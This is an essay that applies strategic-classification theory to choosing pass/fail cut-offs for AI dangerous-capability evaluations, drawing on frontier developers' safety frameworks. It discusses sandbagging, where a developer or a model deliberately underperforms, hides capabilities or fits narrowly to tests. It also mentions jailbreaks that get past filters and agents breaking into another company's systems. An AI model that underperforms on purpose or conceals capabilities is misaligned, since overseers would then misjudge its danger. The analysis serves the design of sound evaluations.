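# Strategic classification and pass/fail cut-offs for dangerous-capability evaluations

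## What a capability cut-off decides, and who gains from a low score

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that are published in advance and applied to people who can adjust to them at a cost. If a bank announces which facts about applicants it uses to approve loans, some applicants will change those facts. Some of them will become safer borrowers as a result, while others will only look safer. Researchers ask which rule the bank should publish if it expects this response. For one common kind of cost, the answer is a simple threshold, shifted by as much as applicants would find it worthwhile to cheat.

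Developers of advanced AI work under similar rules. Before a release, they or outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. If the result is low enough, the developer can release the model with ordinary protections. Otherwise, it must add stronger safeguards before the release. The designer is the party that sets and publishes the rule, and the evaluator is the party that runs the test. At the large AI companies, the developer mostly fills both roles and also controls the model's training. This raises the question of whether the bank's mathematics could help in choosing the cut-off.

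### From a test question to a release decision

Evaluators mostly rely on three kinds of test. The cheapest is a set of questions that stand in for the dangerous task, since nobody can safely ask a model for a working pathogen and test it. In an agent task, the model gets tools, files and a goal, and a program checks what it achieved. ExploitBench, for example, presents 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tracks 16 checkable steps towards running an attacker's code. The most direct and laborious kind is an uplift trial, in which people without expertise attempt a task, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluator compares the groups.

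OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its model Astra, describes a test of 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied the questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio had also tested 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The group's 78th percentile was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31%, treated it as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the cut-off. Astra scored 55.78%.

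One result does not settle the matter. OpenAI runs four such tests for the level of biological capability that it calls High, each with a cut-off of its own:

| Test | Questions | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
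| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the cut-off on three of the four tests, though on the raw scores the count would have been two, and decided as a precaution to treat the model as High. This was a judgement, and OpenAI left open the possibility that laboratory uplift studies would change it. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the three tests that Astra exceeded, because they may have become too easy to be informative. Still, under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

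On dangerous-capability tests, a high score is bad news for the developer. A model passes by scoring at or below the cut-off, whereas higher scores are better on school exams and on the public leaderboards where the same companies compete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which would be an excellent leaderboard result but was part of OpenAI's case for restricting the model. A few tests work the other way. One of OpenAI's newer biology tests measures prediction error, so a more capable model gets a lower number, and Astra passed because its score of 13.13 was above the threshold of 9.40.

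### Score, true capability and danger line

The tacit-knowledge test shows how much a score can differ from what a model is able to do. Its 60 questions cover know-how that people learn at the bench or from colleagues. Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% cut-off. But it refused, or only partly answered, a large share of the questions, because OpenAI trains its models to hold back on such topics. If every one of those responses counts as a success, the score rises to 90%, a difference of 16 questions.

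A model's true capability is the most dangerous performance it could give to someone who tried to draw it out after release, and neither number measures that. A refusal doesn't show whether a person who got round the refusal training would have received a right answer or a confident wrong one. OpenAI describes the adjusted figure as a conservative upper bound on performance, but it also warns that its evaluations give a "lower bound" on potential capabilities, since more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more. The two statements are compatible because the upper bound applies only to what the model could have scored on those questions in those runs, not to what a determined user could get from it later.

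Scores can also be too high. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but it recalled a different flaw that was already public and used it to get full control. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated the result, and it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that version too, and it found two previously unreported flaws.

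The danger line is the level of true capability at which release without extra safeguards becomes unsafe, and for biology it isn't defined as a percentage score. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The 80% cut-off is the score that results from taking the most common expert answer to each question. OpenAI connects it to the danger line through the hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. The hypothesis is reasonable, but if it is wrong, the cut-off could be above or below the danger line, and more careful scoring would not reveal which.

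### Which thresholds carry numbers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers that have published such policies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies mostly describe their thresholds in words, and numbers appear at a more detailed level, in the choice of tests.

OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026, although it had announced in August that it would revise it. A High rating blocks release until safeguards are in place, and a Critical rating also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a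 high-level goal. OpenAI does not quantify "many" or "hardened". It judged that Astra met the threshold after weighing benchmark results and expert-led tests. In the expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower of these, whose wording is typical, covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage inside an organisation that relies on them.

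Only the fourth threshold, on automated research, is partly numerical. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year, so two years' progress in one year would multiply it by 81.

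Even here, Anthropic did not base its decision on a score, so a reader could not have worked it out from all the published scores. In a filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic also states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

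Anthropic's response depends on which capability threshold a model crosses. For the lower weapons threshold, the company uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, controls who may bypass them, and protects the model's weights against theft. For automated research, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work and to have an outside party review its published risk assessment. It separates these plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

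Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) has two tiers. The heaviest duties apply at a Critical Capability Level, and the company begins a proportionate assessment at a lower Tracked Capability Level. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers both tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes these company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws now also shape what companies publish. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definition of catastrophic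 risk in a separate compliance document. The companies' own thresholds therefore remain central to how they respond to the law.

### The buffers now in use

A designer who is unsure of the measurement can leave a margin by placing the cut-off below the danger line. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included an explicit margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and the threshold. This was meant to allow for progress from continued training between rounds of tests. In October 2024, the company replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its version history that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind.

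For now, the companies mostly rely on acting early. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the tracked levels as a trigger for assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but not yet critical. Google DeepMind (2025) had already written that it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's research threshold counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that Astra might be Critical, tightened security and monitoring, and then confirmed the rating on September 1. OpenAI says it followed the same principle in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology.

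These arrangements allow for progress between tests and, more loosely, for measurement error. OpenAI's refusal adjustment addresses one source of error and can be large, as with the 16 questions. An allowance for a developer that trains its model to score below the cut-off would depend on what the developer gains by passing and how hard it is to lower the score. Neither factor is part of a sixfold scaling buffer or a count of refusals.

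### What a developer gains by scoring low

A developer can gain substantially from a low score. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the burden that a possible Critical rating imposes. Work involving Astra had to meet the company's strictest security standard, and many training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they did. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, and it estimates the overhead of such monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. It also delayed parts of the release and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the possible rating accounts for only part of this burden. Still, a score low enough to keep Astra clearly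 below the threshold would have spared the company much of it.

Exploiting this is called sandbagging, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues define as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Either the developer or the model can do it. A developer might train a model to answer virology questions wrongly, or a model might work out that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, without anyone at the company intending it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which shows that models can do this on request. Astra's refusals on the tacit-knowledge test also lowered its score, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse in order to prevent misuse and published the result with and without them, so the refusals were not strategic and do not count as sandbagging.

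An incentive to score low is not evidence that any developer has trained for it, and some companies' conduct in 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenAI used the adjusted score that put Astra over a third cut-off, and gave the model its most restrictive cyber rating. Anthropic declared its research threshold met although its current models had not made that conclusion unavoidable. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, at the end of November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. Both companies were applying rules that they had written and could rewrite, so these cases offer little guidance on how a developer would behave if its model scored a few points above a fixed numerical cut-off imposed from outside.

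## The threshold result of strategic classification, and the cut-off it implies

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, derived the threshold result for decisions about people, such as school admissions and spam filtering.

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that wants to admit promising students. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so counting the books would help the school choose. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, which raises the count without improving the child's prospects. Keeping the rule secret would not reliably prevent this, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Hardt and colleagues therefore ask how well a published rule can work.

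### The game

The players are Jury, who decides, and Contestant, who wants a favourable decision. Contestant's data start in some state x, such as the number of books at home. Each x has a true label h(x), which is +1 if Contestant deserves acceptance and −1 otherwise. There are two moves:

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) for every possible state.
2. Contestant sees f and may move from x to another state y, at a cost c(x,y). Jury then applies f to y.

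Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x,y). The best response is the y that maximizes this payoff, and Contestant stays at x if moving would gain nothing. Jury's payoff is the probability, over the whole population, that the decision on y matches h(x), the label of the original x. Jury sees only the changed data, but gets no credit for accepting an unqualified person who bought books to be accepted.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Jury's best rule is the one that performs best after the other player responds, and it can differ from the best rule for unmanipulated data. According to *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), most later research keeps this core set-up.

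The labels also set the unit of cost. Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so Contestant will move to an accepted state if the move costs less than 2. The figure of 2 is arbitrary. If Jury's outcomes were 1 and 0, acceptance would be worth 1, and every cost would be halved.

### Why a threshold is enough

A separable cost has the form

c(x,y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

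where c₁ gives a value to the state that Contestant leaves and c₂ gives a value to the state that Contestant reaches. Usually they can be the same function. With books, both are simply the price of the collection, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free. What matters is that each state has a price that does not depend on how Contestant got there. Hardt and colleagues add the condition that every value of c₁ is also a value of c₂, which guarantees that Contestant always has a free option.

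With a cost like this, Jury never needs anything more complicated than a threshold on c₂. The proof is short:

1. Contestant's free option gives a payoff of −1 if Jury rejects it. Moving to an accepted state y gives 1 − c(x,y), which is better than −1 exactly when c(x,y) is below 2.
2. The starting point x affects the cost only through c₁(x), which is the same for every destination. So the cheapest accepted state is the one with the lowest c₂(y), wherever Contestant starts. Call this lowest value s.
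3. Contestant therefore gets in exactly when s − c₁(x) is below 2, or in other words when c₁(x) > s − 2.
4. The only thing about f that appears in this condition is s. Jury can replace f with a rule that accepts every y with c₂(y) ≥ s. The new rule has the same lowest accepted value, so it lets in the same people, and Jury's payoff is the same whatever the true labels are.

Suppose the school instead admitted only households with between 100 and 120 books. A family with 300 books could give most of them away at no cost, and a family with 90 could buy ten. The upper limit would exclude no one, so the school could get the same result by requiring at least 100 books.

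The third step also gives the size of the shift. A threshold at s lets in everyone whose original value is above s − 2, so if Jury wants to accept the people above some value t, it should publish t + 2. For example, if 50 books cost exactly as much as admission is worth, a school that wants the families who started with more than 50 books should ask for 100.

This finds the best rule that Jury can publish, but that rule may still classify poorly. If many families with large libraries have children who struggle at school, no threshold on books will sort them correctly, and the theorem shows only that no other published rule would do better. A threshold makes no mistakes if the true label changes from −1 to +1 at a single point on the cost scale.

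### Finding the threshold from examples

So far, Jury has known the label of every possible applicant. In the more realistic version of the game, Jury knows the cost function but has only a sample of applicants, with their original data and true labels. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm searches for the threshold that works best on this sample.

For each example, the algorithm finds the highest threshold that the applicant would still make the effort to reach, which is at most 2 units above the applicant's starting value. The set of applicants who get in changes only at these thresholds, so the algorithm needs to try only these and an infinite threshold that rejects everybody. For each candidate threshold s, it predicts that applicants with starting values above s − 2 will get in, and counts how often this disagrees with the true labels. It then publishes the candidate with the fewest disagreements.

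With enough examples, the result is very likely to come close to the best that any published rule could achieve. Hardt and colleagues point out that this works even when learning the true labels would be computationally intractable. Fine distinctions between applicants can make a label hard to learn, but Contestant's moves blur those distinctions, so Jury could not have used them anyway and only has to search along a line.

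### When the cost isn't separable

Some costs do not fit the formula. For example, an applicant might have several ways to change the data, each with its own cost, and would choose the one that costs least. Hardt and colleagues extend their result to such cases, where the cost is the minimum of several separable costs. Jury sets one threshold for each way of changing the data and accepts only the states that clear all of them. Contestant gets in if at least one way of reaching an accepted state costs less than 2.

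On a single scale, this means the easiest way to change a score determines the shift. A designer who knows only about harder ways will leave too small a margin.

Any cost on a finite set of states is the minimum of enough separable costs, so in principle the extension covers every such cost. But a direct construction uses one separable cost for every pair of states, and the running time grows as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of separable costs. With 1,000 examples, three separable costs take on the order of a billion steps, and ten take on the order of 10³⁰. If the states have a simple geometry, fewer separable costs can give a good approximation.

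For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding Jury's best rule is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. This holds even if Jury knows everyone's true label, and even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance. Their proof uses a distance whose only nonzero values are 1.5 and 2.5. Contestant will accept a cost of 1.5 but not 2.5, so from each state it will move only to certain neighbours, and these sets of neighbours can overlap in any pattern. The proof uses the pattern to encode a logical formula, so that finding Jury's best rule would also determine whether the formula can be true.

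The result concerns the worst case and rules out only very accurate approximations, those whose error shrinks as the population grows. It does not prevent a designer from setting a cut-off on a single score that gets harder to lower the further it is lowered. It matters if the designer combines many test results and developers can make one kind of model look like another in ways that follow no common scale.

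### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried the algorithm on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people post tips about places. The data set has 7,076 tips, half of them labelled as spam. The researchers kept the 15 of its 60 features that best distinguish spam from other tips, and scaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Here the cost of a change is mainly the revenue a spammer loses by making it. For example, a message that advertises a website is worth much less without the link. The researchers set a cost of 1 per standard deviation for decreasing any of seven features, including the numbers of links and phone numbers, and for increasing any of four others, such as the number of followers. Increasing any of the remaining four, which include the numbers of words and capital letters, costs only 0.1, since a spammer can write a longer message without losing anything.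 The researchers call these values "rather arbitrary".

They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that takes no account of gaming. If the spammers had followed the assumed costs exactly, the standard method would have done very badly, so the researchers made the comparison harder for themselves in three ways:

- They added a squared-distance term to the true cost, which makes it no longer separable.
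- They gave their algorithm the wrong cost coefficients, by adding random noise to the true ones. In one set of tests, the assumed and true directions of cost differed by about 23 degrees.
- They varied how far spammers were willing to move, including distances well short of what the theory predicts.

Their classifier still beat the standard one once there was even a little gaming. It also stayed ahead as the errors in the coefficients grew, with gaming fixed at a moderate level of about one standard deviation in the costly direction.

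The researchers also tried hybrids, which mix the standard classifier's weights into the assumed cost. At one extreme, the hybrid keeps the standard classifier's weights and shifts only its threshold. Many hybrids were both accurate and resistant to gaming. This is encouraging for capability tests, because a designer would probably want to keep an existing test and move only the cut-off.

But the researchers computed the spammers' responses from the cost function, assuming that every spammer would respond optimally, rather than observing real spammers. The results are evidence that the method tolerates errors in the estimated costs. They don't show that real spammers respond optimally, let alone that AI companies would.

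### A cut-off of 28

To apply the result to a dangerous-capability test, suppose danger runs from 0 to 100 and the danger line is at 40. A model's score equals its true capability unless the developer trains it to score lower. Each point of reduction costs the developer $1 million, and passing is worth $12 million.

The designer should set the cut-off at 28, 12 points below the danger line of 40, because a developer will pay to lower a model's score by up to 12 points. If the cut-off were just under 40, a developer whose model has a true capability of 45 could spend a little over $5 million on lowering the score and gain $12 million from passing. Every model with a true capability below about 52 would pass.

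| True capability | Cut-off at 40 | Cut-off at 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (safe) | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |
| 35 (safe) | Passes at no cost | Passes after spending $7 million |
| 39 (safe) | Passes at no cost | Passes after spending $11 million |
| 45 (dangerous) | Passes after spending $5 million | Fails |
| 51 (dangerous) | Passes after spending $11 million | Fails |
| 60 (dangerous) | Fails | Fails |

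With the cut-off at 28, all models below 40 pass and no others do. A developer with a model at 40 would have to spend $12 million to gain $12 million, so it does not spend the money.

This is the theorem in different units. If $12 million corresponds to 2 units, one unit is $6 million, or six points. Lower scores have higher values here, so the value of a score is (100 − score)/6. A score of 40 has a value of 10, and a score of 28 a value of 12. Publishing a threshold at 12 lets in everything with an original value above 10.

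The general formula for this kind of cost is

cut-off = danger line − (value of passing ÷ cost per point).

The margin depends on how much passing is worth and how much a point costs, not on how dangerous the models are or how many there are. An error in either amount therefore makes the margin wrong. If passing is really worth $20 million, a cut-off of 28 lets through every model below 48. If a point really costs $2 million, developers will pay for only six points, and safe models from 34 upwards fail.

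Sometimes there is no good cut-off. If a point costs only $250,000, developers will pay for up to 48 points. Even a cut-off of 0 would pass every model below 48, so the designer would have to either pass some dangerous models or fail every model. This case is easy to overlook because the formula still produces a number, here −8.

### Who pays for the margin

The cut-off of 28 sorts every model correctly, but a developer with a safe model at 35 has to spend $7 million on training to make it look safer. That spending benefits nobody if the training changes only the score.

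*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving applicants would have to incur to meet it. The average includes deserving applicants who would give up rather than meet the rule, so the definition does not rely on everyone responding optimally.

Milli and colleagues' main theorem covers the thresholds between the one that would be best if nobody gamed and the fully shifted one, which gives the most accurate decisions after gaming. Moving from the first towards the second makes decisions more accurate, but they prove that any such gain in accuracy also increases the burden. Going beyond the full shift reduces accuracy and increases the burden further. They assume that looking worse takes no effort, that looking better takes more effort the further one goes, and that better-looking applicants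 are more likely to deserve acceptance.

The running example has the same pattern. If safe models are spread evenly between 0 and 40, the burden looks like this:

| Cut-off | Models that pass | Wrong decisions | Average burden per safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below 52 | Dangerous models from 40 to 52 pass | $0 |
| 34 | Below 46 | Dangerous models from 40 to 46 pass | $0.45 million |
| 28 | Below 40 | None | $1.8 million |
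| 22 | Below 34 | Safe models from 34 to 40 fail | $4.05 million |

The first half of the shift removes half of the mistakes and imposes a quarter of the burden of the full shift. Milli and colleagues think that most institutions should choose a point between the two ends. One of their examples is an aid organisation after a disaster, which wants to avoid wasting resources on false claims but would harm people in real need by making them go to great lengths to prove it.

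The argument for stopping halfway seems weaker for dangerous AI capabilities. Milli and colleagues measure accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. A lender can probably accept some bad loans in exchange for a simpler process, but a designer may think that releasing one model that helps people make biological weapons is far worse than delaying many safe ones. In that case, $1.8 million per safe model is cheap. The burden could be much larger than in this example, though. OpenAI's cut-off on its virology test is 31%, and if that were the danger line, a 12-point margin would put the new cut-off at 19%, below the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged. Many models that no one considers dangerous might then need retraining before release.

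The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues use 301,536 credit scores from the United States, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lenders typically require 58 for the best rates. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming a fixed cost for each point gained, the researchers calculate that every increase in the threshold widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. The gap grows faster if one group also has a higher cost per point.

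Developers may differ in the same way. Suppose two companies each have a safe model that scores 35, and that lowering the score costs one of them $1 million a point and the other $2 million. The first spends $7 million and passes. The second would have to spend $14 million, which is more than passing is worth, so its equally safe model fails. No single cut-off is exact for both companies. The designer would have to set a separate cut-off for each company, or set one cut-off for whichever developer can lower scores most cheaply and accept that some of the others' safe models will fail.

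A developer that refuses to game the test is worse off still. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the term over-defence for when the designer shifts the threshold to counter gaming that doesn't happen, and so rejects applicants who would have met the original one. They attribute this to psychological biases, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains. A company might instead refrain out of honesty or fear of getting caught, but the effect on its model is the same. With a cut-off of 28, an honest developer's safe model at 35 fails, while a less scrupulous competitor's model at 39 passes by gaming the test.

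Lv and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, under-defence, where people change their data by more than the theory predicts. A developer that badly wants to be first to market might spend $15 million to gain $12 million, which could get a dangerous model at 42 past the cut-off.

Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution that doesn't know how well people can game its rule could start with the unshifted threshold and tighten it gradually as people learn to game it. This would spare honest developers the stricter threshold at first, but it would also let the first developers who learned to game the test release dangerous models. The approach is therefore better suited to credit scoring than to testing models for pathogen-related capabilities.

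### How this margin differs from existing buffers

Existing policies include several buffers, but their stated purposes are different. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind promised a "safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of evaluation. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the size of this buffer as at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, the same factor as in Anthropic's first policy. A later version of Anthropic's policy allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

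Google DeepMind's current framework uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If models improve faster than expected, the company may lower these thresholds or test more often. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold. These changes make sense for a buffer against progress, because the company is correcting a forecast. Moving the threshold would be risky for a margin against gaming, because a developer that can get it moved after its model fails has an easier option than training the model to pass.

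The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further and requires a "safety margin". It is part of the voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must allow for possible improvements after the assessment, evaluations that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and people getting around safeguards. They must also describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code gives these sources of uncertainty as examples, so the margin could also include an allowance for gaming. But the developer chooses and justifies its own margin, so the developer would have to estimate and report how much it could gain by cheating.

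A margin against gaming covers the difference between a model's score and its true capability on the day of the test, and a buffer against progress covers what the model might be able to do later. A designer worried about both needs to add them. If models in the running example can gain five points between tests, only those with a true capability below 35 are safe to release now, and after subtracting the 12-point margin for gaming, the cut-off should be 23. If the designer uses the same 12 points for both, progress will use up part of the allowance for gaming.

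The units also differ. The designer can convert a sixfold increase in compute into points only by knowing how scores on that particular test grow with scale. Calculating the margin against gaming does not require that forecast, but it does require the two amounts of money, which no company has published for a capability test.

### What the calculation assumes

The cut-off of 28 depends on five premises:

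- The label stays fixed. The theorem judges each decision by Contestant's original state, so a model that starts at 45 still counts as dangerous after its developer has trained it to score 28. If the training also made the model less capable of harm, failing it might be a mistake.
- The designer knows the cost, and the cost grows with distance. Developers stop at 12 points because the thirteenth would cost more than it brings in. If a single training run could take any model from any score down to 28 for the same price, the margin would not separate the safe models from the dangerous ones.
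- The rule is public. A developer can aim for exactly 28 only if it knows the test and the cut-off, and the calculation relies on its doing so.
- The designer commits to the rule. Under a cut-off of 28, safe models with true capabilities between 28 and 40 all end up with a score of 28. A designer who looks at this group afterwards will see that every model in it is safe, and may feel that the rule is too strict. But if developers expect the designer to relax it, dangerous models will pass as well.
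- Labelled examples exist. The algorithm learns from applicants' original data, before any gaming, together with their true labels. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, study a designer who sees only the changed data, as applicants arrive one after another. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes by any method without randomness grows in proportion to the number of different changes open to an applicant, even when a perfect rule exists.

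## What training to pass does to the model

In the threshold theorem, changing the data never changes the true label. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies this as one of the field's key assumptions and relaxes it, so that changing the data can also change the true outcome.

The assumption is doubtful for AI models. A developer that wants a lower score trains the model, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Those weights are what the designer is judging. The training may leave the model as dangerous as before, or it may make the model safer, in which case a cut-off of 28 in the running example is too strict.

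### What a determined user could still get

The effect of the training depends on how much of the capability a determined user could still get from the released model. If the training removes the capability, the user gets little, because it is hard to restore. If the training only conceals it, the user gets all of it once they find a way to bring it out. Narrow fitting mainly changes the results on the tested tasks, so the user gets the old performance by asking for something that was not on the test.

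These definitions concern the outcome, not the motive. A developer may sincerely try to delete a model's knowledge of pathogens but only conceal it, in which case a little further training brings it back. Developers can also conceal a capability deliberately, by training a model to keep it without showing it on a test.

Filters placed around a model are harder to classify. Many companies run separate classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. The weights stay the same, but the model scores low when it is tested through the filter. Whether the danger has fallen depends on the user's access, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, while someone who uses it over the internet has to get past the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) expect such classifiers to stop many attacks but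 not all. Rathi and Radford (2026) are more pessimistic in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and write that jailbreaks, prompts that get round safeguards, defeat even these defences and are easy to find.

Counting the filter would also defeat the purpose of the rule, because filters are among the safeguards a failing model needs. If a filter could bring the score under the cut-off, the model would pass, and the developer would no longer have to keep the filter. It therefore makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the model without its filters and decide separately whether the filters are good enough.

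### Gaming and improvement

Researchers in strategic classification call a response gaming if it changes only the decision, and improvement if it also changes the quality that the decision is about. For example, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulate job applicants who can change four facts about themselves. In the simulation, education and computer skills make an applicant better qualified, while a higher previous salary or a longer self-reported coding history only makes the applicant look better. By these definitions, removal is improvement, while concealment and narrow fitting are gaming.

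Whether a rule leads people to improve or to game it depends on how easily they can substitute one for the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, explain this with a class that has a test and homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy their homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, students will cheat. But if the test and the homework each count for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Students will then study, even though cheating would raise their test score faster and copying would raise their homework score faster.

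This fails if gaming is too easy. If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, a student can match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and has 12 minutes left to raise the grade further. No weighting of the two scores can make studying worthwhile. At 3 points an hour, the same substitution would take 80 minutes, so studying is faster. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a rule that rewards higher scores can bring about the desired effort exactly when no such substitution saves effort, and that a weighted sum of the scores is then enough.

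The example suggests using several different tests for each dangerous capability. Removing the capability lowers all the results at once, whereas a developer that relies on narrow fitting has to repeat it for each test. But concealing the capability might also lower all the results at once, in which case extra tests would not make removal more attractive.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows how each kind of effort affects each score. This is a demanding assumption. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove that designing rules that bring about improvement is at least as hard as finding out which variables cause which. They define improvement as the average change a rule causes in people's true labels, and count a rule that causes no positive change as an incentive to game. For example, a software company might favour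 applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but it produces extra contributions and no extra skill if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company cannot tell which will happen from the correlation between skill and contributions alone.

They also prove that it takes causal knowledge to construct the kind of cost function that Milli and colleagues used to calculate the social burden of a rule, because the function has to describe how hard it is to change the true quality.

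A model's capability causes its test score, so pushing the score down does not in itself make the model less capable. A rule based on the score can still lead to real improvement as well as gaming. Miller and colleagues give an example with three variables in a chain, in which the rule uses only the last one. People still improve if the easiest way to change the last variable involves changing the first one as well. In an AI model, the chain could run from training data on virology, through the ability to help with virus experiments, to the score. Even a crude test makes models safer if leaving out the data is the easiest way to get a low score, but not if it is easier to change the answers directly.

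A fall from 45 to 34 on a capability test may or may not reflect a real loss of capability, and the score alone doesn't show which. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) describes a case where one visible number depends on two hidden factors, only one of which affects the true outcome, so the number can change without the outcome changing. The developer may be no better able than the designer to tell whether the capability fell. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who do not fully know the rule or what causes what. A developer that has retrained its model and seen the score fall might well be in that position.

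### Who is most tempted to game

The choice between gaming and improvement also depends on how far an applicant is from the threshold. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let each applicant manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and the effect of either is uncertain. Their main result on behaviour is that applicants just short of the threshold choose manipulation, however small the difference in effort, because they would probably pass either way.

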